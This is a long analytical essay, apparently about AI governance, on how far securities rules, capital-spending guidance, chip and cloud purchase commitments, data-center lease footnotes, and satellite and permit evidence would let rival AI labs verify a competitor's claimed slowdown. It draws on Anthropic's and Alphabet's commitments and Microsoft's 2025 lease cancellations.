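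Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, limits what a company can tell investors in private. A listed company that deliberately gives material information to analysts, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must publish the information at the same time. If it discloses the information unintentionally, it must publish it promptly. Without this rule, a bluffing company could announce a spending cut in public and privately reassure its largest shareholders that the data centers would go ahead. A company can still share such information with people who agree to keep it secret, such as its bankers.

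The rule lets companies release some material information outside SEC filings. Meta lists its own websites and Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts among the places where it may do so. A rival that read only the filings could be late to learn of a change in plans.

### Whether this makes guidance more than cheap talk

Two hypothetical companies each forecast $100 billion of capital spending for next year and say they are being cautious about AI. The first company's board has already approved $130 billion, so its forecast is a lie, and board papers and purchase orders could prove it. The second company's board has approved $100 billion, but in April it learns that a competitor is pressing ahead and raises the budget to $130 billion. The second company has not committed fraud, because fraud depends on what its executives believed when they made the forecast, not on whether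 they kept to it.

Both companies end up spending $130 billion, and a rival that slowed down in response to either forecast has lost ground. Legal liability makes a forecast better evidence of a company's current plan than a statement with no consequences for lying, but it does little to stop the company from changing that plan. This is a serious gap in an assurance problem, because even a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown has good reason to speed up again if it begins to doubt the others.

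Even the protection against outright lies is limited. Only people who bought or sold a company's securities can sue it for damages under Rule 10b-5, so a competitor that slowed down because of a false forecast has no claim as a competitor. Investors must set out specific facts that strongly suggest deception before a court will normally let them see internal documents. They may also have no loss to recover if the company exceeded its spending forecast because business was good.

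A company can further reduce its legal risk by being vague or by giving no forecast. A promise to spend "significantly" more is hard to prove false. Microsoft gave no annual capex figure in January, and such silence is also fairly safe. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors cannot sue under SEC Rule 10b-5(b) over an omission unless it makes something the company did say misleading. Some courts recognize a narrow duty to update earlier statements, but a company that reverses its plans in November can often wait until its January results to say so.

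Companies must report certain major events on the SEC's Form 8-K, generally within four business days. The SEC's list of events does not include a change in spending plans, although ending an important contract can require a report. Companies can also file the form voluntarily, but Strauss and colleagues examined more than 7,800 AI-related 8-K filings and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. A rival should therefore not count on a company to disclose voluntarily that it has abandoned a slowdown it was praised for.

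A deliberate 5% cut in capital spending would be hard to distinguish from ordinary forecasting error. The increases at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in 2026 and the shortfalls at Meta in 2023 and Tencent in 2025 ranged from about 10% to 23%, and none required deception. A company that wanted rivals to notice a cut would do better to state how many chips it had cancelled and which project it had postponed, since executives could face liability if those facts were false. It could still reorder the chips the next day, and its rivals might not find out for three months.

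## Commitments to buy chips and cloud capacity

A purchase commitment is a contractual promise to buy goods or services in the future. A company that wants to reorder cancelled chips has to make one before it spends any money, and companies disclose their large commitments before they pay. Commitments therefore cover spending further in the future than capital spending forecasts do. For example, if a cloud company orders $30 billion of chips in November 2026 for delivery in 2028, the order should be part of the commitments it reports for the end of 2026, but it adds nothing to capital spending until the chips arrive.

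### What companies have to disclose

US accounting standards define an unconditional purchase obligation as a promise to pay fixed or minimum amounts in the future for goods or services. Take-or-pay contracts are the usual example. A buyer must disclose the obligation in the notes to its accounts if the contract has more than a year to run, the buyer cannot easily cancel it, and the parties negotiated it as part of financing the facilities that will supply the goods or services. A contract also counts as hard to cancel if the penalty for leaving is so large that the buyer will almost certainly stay. The notes must give the fixed part of the total and, if the company can determine it, the amount due in each of the next five years.

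A chip order not used to raise finance can fall outside this standard, so the SEC's rules matter too. From 2003, most listed companies had to include a table of contractual obligations in their annual reports. It sorted debts, leases and purchase obligations into amounts due within one year, in one to three years, in three to five years, and later. The SEC dropped the requirement in November 2020, reasoning that much of the table repeated information in the accounts. Companies must still describe their material cash requirements for the next 12 months and, separately, for the period after that, but they can choose the format.

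Alphabet's disclosures are less informative because they don't include a table of payments by year. In its second-quarter report, Alphabet (2026) gave a total of $811.0 billion in purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, of which $200.7 billion was short-term. A rival planning its own training runs would want to know when the other $610.3 billion falls due, but the report doesn't show whether most of it is due in, for example, 2028 or 2035. The total appears in management's discussion of the results, which is unaudited.

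### How much of Alphabet's $924 billion is for its own use

Alphabet's purchase commitments had reached $924.4 billion by the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than four and a half times the company's expected capex for all of 2026. The commitments cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers.

Google can use the chips for its own models and products, rent them to cloud customers, or sell them. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and began recording revenue from sales of complete TPU systems in the second quarter. Alphabet expects most of the revenue from its existing sales agreements to come in 2027. Chips it buys to resell are inventory, not capex, so part of the $924 billion will never count as capital spending. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet said on the October call that inventory for TPU sales was one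 reason its free cash flow was negative in the third quarter.

Alphabet does not publish a split between these uses, but its accounts allow a rough estimate of the share that will serve customers with signed contracts. In the second quarter, Google Cloud had revenue of $24.8 billion and non-staff costs of $9.0 billion, or 36 cents per dollar of revenue. Alphabet's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, was $567.7 billion at the end of September and came mainly from Google Cloud. At 36 cents per dollar, serving it would cost about $207 billion, or 22% of Alphabet's purchase commitments. If large AI contracts cost 70 cents per dollar instead, the figure would be $397 billion, or 43%.

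These figures could be too high, because Google already owns some of the equipment it will use, or too low, because customers who have not yet signed will also need capacity. The remainder also includes servers for Search and YouTube, not just for Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

If Google used fewer chips for its own AI work, waiting customers could take the rest, as at Microsoft, and the total might not fall. Anthropic is one of Google's customers, so a competitor could speed up with the chips Google did not use.

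Changes in the total are also hard to interpret. Alphabet's commitments grew by nearly $500 billion in the second quarter, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), and by only $113 billion in the third. That looks like a sharp slowdown. But the total also shrinks as suppliers deliver, so a rival has to add deliveries back:

new commitments = closing total − opening total + deliveries

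If the $200.7 billion of short-term commitments falls due evenly over the year, suppliers delivered about $50 billion in the third quarter, and Alphabet made about $164 billion of new commitments, more than three times its capex for the quarter. Companies sign contracts this large at irregular intervals, so one quiet quarter after a record one is weak evidence of restraint. If Alphabet had made no new commitments, the total would have fallen by about 6%.

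### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in the November 10 amendment to its prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

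These dates imply that Anthropic's bills would keep rising even if it never signed another contract. The commitments for October 2027 to December 2030 come to about $381 billion, or $117 billion a year, two-thirds more than in the first 12 months. Anthropic could therefore decide to slow down now and still report much higher computing costs in 2028.

A rival also has to check what each published total includes. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) calculated commitments of $542–567 billion from the original prospectus of October 26. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), published the same day, gave a figure of up to $750 billion, which included chip leases. Anyone who compared Forlini's total with the November total would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had grown by about 60% in two weeks.

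Some of the growth seems to be real. A draft of the prospectus listed $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By November 2, these figures had risen to $121.3 billion and $44.9 billion.

### How exit terms decide what a slowdown looks like

The November 2 amendment commits Anthropic to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The amendment put Anthropic's total commitments at $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that depended on unmet conditions or came with a right to terminate, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The table compares five of the contracts.

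| Supplier | Amount and period | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any difference, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, or cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
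| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, ending in 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Lambda, a specialist AI cloud company | $34.9 billion of a larger commitment | This part ends if Lambda does not secure a lease on its facility |

A slowdown might never show in Anthropic's payments to Google, because Anthropic has committed to a minimum that averages about $16.5 billion a year. If the minimum applied each year and Anthropic used only $10 billion of computing in one year, it would owe Google another $6.5 billion, so it would pay the same as if it had used the full amount. If Google instead settled up at the end of the contract, Anthropic's payments could fall before then, but it would still owe the full minimum.

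The SpaceX contracts, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, would be much easier to cut. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Rivals might not find out immediately. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recounts that SpaceX told the SEC in June that its agreements with Anthropic were part of its ordinary business. Companies must report the end of a material contract on Form 8-K only if the contract falls outside the ordinary course of business. Unless Anthropic announced its exit, the clearest evidence might be lower SpaceX revenue in the April–June quarter, which SpaceX would probably report in August.

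Even then, a rival should hesitate to call it restraint if Anthropic drops SpaceX as a supplier. Anthropic told investors that its short-term computing capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, and that it intends to switch to multi-year contracts. A lab racing as fast as it could would also drop its most expensive supplier once cheaper chips arrived. Leaving SpaceX would suggest a slowdown only if Anthropic did not replace the capacity.

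The industry as a whole might not slow down either. SpaceX told the SEC that if the agreements ended, it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. If Anthropic held back, Grok could end up with more computing power.

A buyer's commitments can fall for reasons other than a decision to slow down. If Lambda failed to secure its lease, Anthropic's commitments would fall by $34.9 billion, or almost 4%, even if Anthropic had not changed its plans. Nscale, another cloud supplier, has promised only its best efforts to raise the money for its part. If Microsoft delivered late, Anthropic could cancel either because it had decided to slow down or because it had found faster delivery elsewhere.

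Anthropic has more freedom in a newer program, Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips in dedicated data centers. It reserves the buildings early but waits to commit to chips until it is surer what it needs. If Anthropic decided to slow down, it could sign fewer chip leases without cancelling any, so a rival would have to notice that expected leases were missing.

### Checking a buyer against its suppliers

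When both parties to a contract publish accounts, a rival can compare them. For the third quarter, Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. SpaceX earned 34.5% of its $14.6 billion revenue that quarter, or about $5.03 billion, from a company identified only as "Customer B". Neither company's filing links the two figures, but Bloomberg reported on October 29 that Customer B was Anthropic, and the amounts are consistent with this.

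The buyer, Anthropic, also disclosed more in its filing than the seller, SpaceX. In its June prospectus, SpaceX disclosed a price of $1.25 billion a month and said either side could give notice after three months. By October the price was rising toward $3.1 billion a month and the earliest notice date had moved to January. Investors learned of the new terms from Anthropic because SpaceX had not named Anthropic in a filing since June.

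Backlogs allow a similar check on the large cloud companies. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the cloud division's backlog of roughly $578 billion. If the two companies cut the contract in half, the backlog would fall by up to $55 billion, or nearly 10%, unless other customers filled the gap. Amazon's accounts also contain evidence about the delivery of computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon meets its delivery targets.

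However, backlogs tend to leave out the contracts that a lab would cut first if it were slowing down. Alphabet excludes cancellable contracts and those with an original expected term of a year or less, according to its *FAQs and General Information*. If a lab rented chips from Google under a contract it could cancel freely, cancelling would not change the reported backlog.

Chip companies are another source. Peterson (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, indicated on its September earnings call that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and 10 in 2028. Peterson estimated that Anthropic had about 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026. A forecast in gigawatts is useful because it measures electrical power, so a cut would be visible even if chip prices rose, but this forecast is an unaudited remark by a supplier.

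Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reports how much it has committed to buy from suppliers and what share of its revenue comes from its biggest customers. It does not usually name those customers, and many are manufacturers that build the chips into servers for someone else. Its accounts are therefore more useful for detecting an industry-wide slowdown than for checking on one lab.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft may not need any of these documents, because they compete with Anthropic and also run the data centers it uses. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may gain insight into its computing needs, which could inform their own strategies. A cloud company can often tell when a customer's chips are idle, long before the customer publishes its accounts. OpenAI and the Chinese labs can't observe Anthropic's use of those clouds in this way.

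### One promise in several sets of accounts

Adding up commitments across companies counts some of the same computing power more than once. Suppose a lab promises a cloud company $100 billion. To serve the lab, the cloud company promises a chip designer $50 billion, and the designer promises a manufacturer $20 billion. The three buyers report commitments totaling $170 billion, and the three suppliers report backlogs totaling $170 billion. Someone who added the commitments to the backlogs would count $340 billion of AI spending, although the lab has promised to pay only $100 billion.

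Anthropic's contract with Google works much like this. The minimum payment is a commitment for Anthropic and backlog for Alphabet, and the chips that Alphabet orders to meet it add to Alphabet's own $924 billion of commitments. The chain can also pass through companies that outsiders know little about. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a reported plan for a special-purpose company to borrow about $36 billion, buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Alphabet's backlog also includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake.

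A rival could also double count a cut. If the lab in the example cancelled its contract, its commitments and the cloud company's backlog would both fall by $100 billion. The rival should count that drop only once, because both figures reflect the same decision. The cloud company might not change its chip orders, because it could rent the capacity to someone else.

### Financial intelligence as a way to verify an agreement

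Governments already trace payments to find money launderers and buyers of parts for banned weapons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists financial intelligence among ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs or data centers. It groups financial intelligence with satellite imagery, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers because these methods can work even if the suspected country grants little or no access.

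Spending is probably better evidence that a large data center exists than of what it is used for. A buyer can hardly spend $30 billion on chips without leaving records at banks, suppliers and electricity companies. But a lab pays the same price for a chip whether it uses the chip to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions, and using chips it already owns requires no new purchase. A government could also hide its spending by paying through front companies or from a secret budget.

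Unlike an intelligence agency, a competitor cannot see bank records, but it can still expose a false claim by comparing public filings. If a lab said it had stopped expanding while a listed supplier reported large new orders from it, rivals would have good reason to demand an explanation. The comparison cannot prove that a lab has stopped, because the lab might have signed with a supplier that publishes no accounts. Under an agreement to slow down, filings would be most useful for deciding where inspectors should look.

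### Whether long commitments make a later cut more convincing

A company that cuts back despite long contracts appears to make a sacrifice. If Anthropic stopped using Amazon's capacity, it would still owe an average of about $11 billion a year, but rivals could not tell from its accounts that the chips were idle. They could more easily see that Anthropic had paid to renegotiate the contract, if either company disclosed it.

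Like prepayments for chips, the same contracts also discourage a company from cutting back. Anthropic is particularly exposed because many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, a little over 1% of the commitments it reported in November. As Kahn notes, Anthropic told investors that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet those commitments.

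Anthropic has some room for a bad year. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. The same cushion could pay for some voluntary restraint, but only with whatever weak demand had not already used up.

The contracts also put more pressure on Anthropic to earn revenue than to train frontier models, because it could meet Amazon's minimum just by serving customers. A short pause, such as the training delay Anthropic announced in November, need not affect contracts that run into the 2030s.

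Long contracts make a spending cut more convincing evidence of restraint only if they deter cuts proportionally more among companies that are not slowing down. In the earlier example, 50% of companies that were slowing down cut their spending, as did 10% of the others, and a cut raised the probability of restraint from 10% to 36%. Suppose long contracts reduce those shares to 15% and 3%. A cut is still five times as likely from a company that is slowing down, so the probability is still 36%, but rivals see fewer cuts. If the shares were instead 15% and 1%, the probability would rise to about 63%.

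Take-or-pay terms give some reason to expect this larger effect. A company that only wants to save money gains little by using less capacity if it has to pay for it anyway, so these terms should discourage ordinary cost-cutting. But they don't prevent late deliveries or a supplier's failure to raise finance, either of which can reduce spending at companies that are still racing.

An early slowdown is more likely to show up in new contracts than in old ones, because a company can stop signing contracts without paying a penalty. A lab that thought it might want to slow down could also pay extra for contracts that are easy to leave. Rivals would struggle to interpret that too, because a lab unsure of its future sales would want the same flexibility. A short contract may also be the supplier's choice. Elon Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term in its deal with Anthropic.

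## Data-center leases signed, delayed and cancelled

Chips are no use without a building and a power supply, and these take longer to arrange. Companies rent many of their data centers, often signing the lease years before the landlord finishes construction. A company that decided to slow down could immediately stop signing leases and try to get out of some it had already signed. Whether a rival would notice depends on how far along each lease was.

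### From letter of intent to balance sheet

A tenant often begins with a letter of intent, which sets out the main terms of a possible lease but normally doesn't oblige either side to complete it. It may also hold an option to rent more space later. The tenant's accounts include neither, so it can abandon either one without the change appearing in its filings.

A binding lease that a company has signed on an unfinished building is called a lease not yet commenced. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) explains that US accounting rules keep such a lease off the balance sheet until the landlord makes the building available. Until then, the company includes it in a footnote that gives one total for all such leases and the range of years in which they will start. Microsoft's leases start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2034.

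At handover, the tenant records an asset for its right to use the building and a liability for the rent it owes. Suppose a company agrees to pay $100 million a year for 15 years. The lease adds $1.5 billion to the footnote while the building is unfinished. At handover, that amount leaves the footnote and about $1.04 billion appears on the balance sheet. The second figure is smaller because accountants discount future payments (here at 5% a year). If the company cancels before handover, the $1.5 billion also leaves the footnote, but nothing appears on the balance sheet.

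A rival could try to use this difference to detect cancellations:

closing total = opening total + leases signed − leases handed over − leases cancelled

The company publishes both totals, and its accounts allow a rough estimate of the leases handed over. From these, a rival can estimate signings minus cancellations, but not either figure alone. The result would be the same if the company signed $30 billion of leases and cancelled $10 billion, or signed $20 billion and cancelled nothing.

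| Stage | What the tenant's filings show | Trace if the tenant leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent or option | Nothing | None |
| Signed lease on an unfinished building | Part of one total in a footnote | A lower total, unless new leases make up for it |
| Lease after handover | An asset and a liability | Both disappear, perhaps with a termination charge |

Some signed leases are also less firm than the total suggests. Microsoft discloses that some of its leases depend on contractual conditions, but not what share of the total they make up. BTW Media points out that it also doesn't name the sites or landlords or give the amount of power. If a condition fails, a lease could lapse without Microsoft deciding to slow down.

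Companies can disagree about what counts as a lease. PayPal includes data centers among its leases, while its competitor Block has treated the cost of similar facilities as a product development expense, according to Bloomberg's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026).

### How much the companies have signed for

In their latest filings, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle reported about $1.3 trillion of leases that had not yet started, by Sean's count. In February, Fortune (2026) put the total at $662 billion, so it roughly doubled in nine months. The table gives figures for four of the companies, but those for Microsoft and Oracle predate their latest filings.

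| Company | Leases not yet commenced | Date | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $356 billion | September 2026 | Up 27.5% in three months |
| Microsoft | $329.1 billion | June 2026 | Up 67% in three months |
| Oracle | $261 billion | Early 2026 | Up from $248 billion in November 2025 |
| Alphabet | $152 billion, including "other obligations" | September 2026 | Leases up 53.2% in three months |

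The Meta figure is an estimate, made by applying Sean's growth rate to the $279.0 billion that BTW Media reported for June. The Oracle figure comes from a summary of a Bloomberg analysis by Baxtel, a data-center directory. Alphabet gave its total on its October earnings call, according to Fitzgerald, and that total includes unspecified obligations besides leases.

These totals move in large jumps. Meta's rose by $96 billion in the second quarter and by about $77 billion in the third, including $68 billion of leases signed in July. Had Meta signed those leases in October instead, the total in the footnote would have grown by only about $9 billion in the third quarter. A rival would have seen growth nearly stop, even though Meta's plans had not changed.

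Much data-center space is for ordinary cloud computing. Only about 2 of Microsoft's roughly 12 gigawatts of data-center capacity are used for AI chips, according to 李's *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*, which relays a Bloomberg report from September 2026. Microsoft could therefore sign far fewer leases and still expand its AI capacity quickly.

Companies also commit money to data centers through part-ownership and rent guarantees. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will start paying to lease them in 2029 and 2028, respectively. Alphabet guarantees $48.0 billion of other companies' data-center rent, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, as Sean (2026) reports in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, warns that joint ventures and similar arrangements obscure obligations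 that fall due only if something goes wrong. A rival that read only the lease footnote could therefore think a company had changed how much it planned to build when it had only changed how it financed the building.

### Microsoft's cancellations in 2025

On February 21, 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had cancelled US leases totaling "a couple of hundred" megawatts with at least two private landlords. They learned this from industry contacts, not from a filing. Gizmodo's account of the note said Microsoft was also turning fewer preliminary agreements into leases, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had moved some planned foreign spending to the United States.

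A cancellation of that size would have been hard to find in Microsoft's accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, of which a third, or $2.7 billion, pays for the real estate and power equipment. Even if the total rent were twice that $2.7 billion, it would be less than 6% of the $92.7 billion that Microsoft reported for June 2025 in leases that had not yet begun.

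On March 26, TD Cowen raised its estimate of abandoned projects in the United States and Europe to 2 gigawatts, which the trade publication DCD noted included deferrals as well as cancellations. In April, Microsoft confirmed that it was pausing some early-stage projects, including three sites in Licking County, Ohio, where it had planned to invest $1 billion. Because Microsoft owned the Ohio land, the pause could not have appeared in its lease footnote.

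According to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, Microsoft said it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas but would still grow strongly in every region. It also said its plan to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that fiscal year was on track.

*Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that the 2 gigawatts Microsoft had given up were covered only by non-binding letters of intent, and that the company still had about 5 gigawatts of binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028. But it also found that Microsoft had stopped signing new leases and had frozen 1.5 gigawatts of its own construction. The construction freeze mattered more in the short run, because those sites should have opened in 2025 and 2026, whereas the missing leases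 would have little effect before 2027.

Microsoft's lease footnote provided weaker and later evidence of the same pattern. The total fell from about $117 billion in June 2024 to $92.7 billion a year later. Landlords handed over many buildings during that year, which may explain the entire fall. If so, signings and cancellations roughly balanced, as one would expect during a freeze. But Microsoft didn't publish the June 2025 figure until the end of July, five months after TD Cowen's first note and seven months after SemiAnalysis alerted its clients.

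### What a rival would have got wrong

TD Cowen said in March 2025 that Microsoft had pulled back from data-center leases because it had more capacity than its demand forecasts justified and had decided not to support some additional training by OpenAI. The Decoder reported that SemiAnalysis also pointed to the end of OpenAI's exclusive reliance on Microsoft's cloud and to weak demand for Microsoft's own AI products. Neither firm attributed the pullback to a wish to develop frontier AI more slowly.

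Later reporting supports the first explanation. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CFO's AI Spending Runs Up Against Tech Bubble Fears* (2026) reports that in late 2024 Hood doubted the company's internal projections and feared that spending was getting out of hand. The article appeared more than a year after the first cancellations became public.

For a few months, a rival could have misread Microsoft's spending figures as a sign of restraint. Its capital spending fell from $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $21.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025, just as the reports of cancellations appeared. Microsoft attributed the dip to the timing of lease deliveries. Spending then recovered, reaching about $88 billion for the fiscal year and $145 billion for the next.

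By October 2025, Microsoft was short of capacity. "We know we're behind. We do need to spend," said Amy Hood, its chief financial officer (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). The company planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% in one fiscal year. By early November, it had committed more than $60 billion to neoclouds, specialist companies that rent out AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025).

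The shortage continued into 2026. Microsoft restricted new cloud subscriptions in important regions of the United States and Europe, and some customers went to competitors. 李 writes that many Microsoft executives came to regret the pause. In *微软新增逾1300亿美元数据中心租约，计划将算力扩大逾两倍*, 鲍 reports that the company now plans to have more than 38 gigawatts of capacity by 2032. 鲍 also reports that the value of its leases that had not yet started rose from $196.6 billion to $329.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly increase in its history.

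A rival that read the early reports as restraint would have been right that Microsoft was deliberately holding back, but wrong about why and therefore about how long the pause would last. SemiAnalysis had good evidence that construction was frozen, and the later shortage suggests that the freeze had real effects. But Hood was worried about weak demand, so strong demand removed the reason for caution. A company that wanted to slow frontier AI would have had to keep holding back while customers waited, but Microsoft sped up at that point.

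The rival would also have been looking at the wrong company, because much of the frontier training at stake was OpenAI's, and OpenAI could take it to other suppliers. Even if Microsoft had retreated permanently, the rival would have learned little about how fast OpenAI planned to go.

Microsoft has been dropping projects again in the autumn of 2026. In October, it cancelled a UK data-center project with the neocloud Nscale, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). In November, it let an option lapse that would have more than doubled an existing arrangement with Nscale in Texas, Scott (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) reports that Microsoft is reviewing its neocloud projects and abandoning some it considers risky. In June, Microsoft had $329.1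 billion of leases that had not yet started, so doubts about particular suppliers are a much more likely explanation than restraint.

### Checking leases against buildings

Data centers are hard to hide, so outsiders can check what companies say against what gets built. Local governments publish many building permits, which can give a project's size and estimated cost. Environmental permits often list the backup generators, whose number and size roughly indicate how much electricity the site will need. Utilities' filings may show when a large new customer expects to be connected to the grid.

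Satellite images show whether construction is keeping up with these plans. The research group Epoch AI combines them with permits and company announcements to estimate the capacity of large AI data centers. Cooling equipment is especially informative because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. If a site has permits for 300 megawatts but images show cooling units on only two of six identical halls, perhaps 100 megawatts are close to ready. Epoch AI was tracking 96 of the largest AI sites on November 18, 2026, with 76 operating and 20 under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026).

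Physical evidence can help distinguish a delay a company chose from one it could not avoid. Patel and colleagues published photographs of Microsoft sites where groundwork was progressing slowly but nobody was putting up the buildings. Their research indicated that the projects already had electricity and all the necessary approvals, which ruled out the most common excuses for delay. They concluded that Microsoft had slowed down on purpose, but the photographs could not show whether it was worried about AI or about its budget.

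The same methods can support a company's claim that its suppliers are to blame. After Hood attributed October's $5 billion cut in forecast spending to late deliveries, Business Insider used satellite images of the neoclouds' sites to look for the cause, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). A rival therefore doesn't have to rely entirely on Hood's word. Delays were also common across the industry. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026) reported in July that as much as half of the capacity due that year could be late.

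Matching a building to a lease is harder. The footnotes don't list addresses, and developers often apply for permits through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. A satellite image can show a finished hall but not who has rented it or what its chips are used for. When a company abandons a letter of intent, images may show only an empty field, because construction wasn't due to start for another two years.

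Images and permits fill some of the gaps in financial reporting. They cover OpenAI and other companies that don't publish accounts, and they can reveal a halted building site within weeks, while a listed company's next quarterly report may be months away.

### When another tenant takes the site

When Microsoft pulled back in 2025, other companies took over some of the capacity. According to Fidelity, TD Cowen found that Google had taken over capacity abroad and Meta had done so in the United States, although DCD placed Meta's share in Europe. TechRadar's *Microsoft skirts around rumors that it has cancelled several data center projects* reports that Microsoft also passed up an option to buy $12 billion of capacity from the neocloud CoreWeave, and that OpenAI took it instead.

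A year later, Oracle had pulled back from expanding the campus in Abilene, Texas, that it was developing for OpenAI, and Microsoft and Meta were reportedly in talks to take capacity there, according to Particle News.

Alphabet has arranged some of these replacements in advance by guaranteeing tenants' rent. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the data center. The building would stay in use, or at least available to one of the largest AI developers, even if its first tenant dropped out of the race.

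A company that gives up a data-center lease out of restraint is worse off if a competitor then leases the site. Suppose two labs have 1,000 megawatts each and the first gives up a lease on another 300. If nobody else leases the site, both labs stay at 1,000 megawatts. If the second lab leases it, their combined capacity is the same as if the first had kept the lease, but the second lab now has 30% more than the first.

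That loss makes the exit more convincing, but a competitor that has just acquired 300 megawatts has less reason to slow down. In a weak market, the site is more likely to stay empty, which would lower the industry's total, but giving it up is weaker evidence of restraint.

A company could keep data-center capacity out of use by holding on to the lease and leaving the building empty. Its accounts would not reveal this, just as they do not reveal idle chips, but rivals might see from thermal satellite images that the cooling units were cold.

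## From money spent to frontier training

A rival can tell from warm cooling units that a data center is running, but not what work the tenant runs there. R&D compute is the computing power a company uses to develop models, including experiments and training runs. Inference means running a trained model, mostly to serve customers. A company slows frontier AI by cutting R&D compute, but its published spending figures usually combine R&D compute with inference. A rival that believes a spending cut is real still has to estimate how much research will stop, and when.

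### Turning dollars into R&D compute

Money buys chips at a certain price, the chips join an installed fleet some time later, and the company assigns part of that fleet to R&D:

fleet this year = fleet last year − retired chips + (spending on chips × computing power per dollar)

R&D compute = fleet this year × share used for R&D

Here "spending on chips" means the cost of chips that start work this year, whenever the company ordered them.

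Companies spend only part of their capex on servers and the chips inside them. At Alphabet, the share is around 60%. It is higher for a data center built only for AI, where chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

A renting lab's fleet is whatever it rents at the time, so capex is a poor guide to the fleet's size. Tully found that Anthropic's capex was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, about 5% of its compute and infrastructure expense, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports as $8.945 billion.

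Two published trends give a rough estimate of how fast computing power per dollar is rising. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Capex at the four hyperscalers grew 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Dividing one by the other gives:

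2.5 / 1.84 ≈ 1.36

So a dollar buys about 36% more computing power each year. The estimate is crude because it compares worldwide chip sales with the spending of four companies, and that spending also pays for buildings and warehouses. The true figure could easily be 20% or 50%.

At 36%, a company that cuts its chip spending by 20% still adds more computing power than it did the year before:

0.80 × 1.36 ≈ 1.09

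If computing power per dollar rises by about 36% a year, a company that cuts its spending by 20% still adds about 9% more computing power than it did the year before. It would have to cut spending by about 26% to add the same amount. If computing power per dollar rose by only 20% a year, the 20% cut would reduce the amount added by 4%. If it rose by 50%, the company would add 20% more.

### What a cut does to the whole fleet

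New chips add to the computing power a company already has. If a company has 100 units at the end of 2026, has retired nothing, and has bought 2.5 times as much each year as the year before, it added 60 of those units in 2026, 24 in 2025, about 10 in 2024, and so on. The table shows how many units it would have at the end of 2027 under different budgets, assuming that chips are in use in the year the company pays for them.

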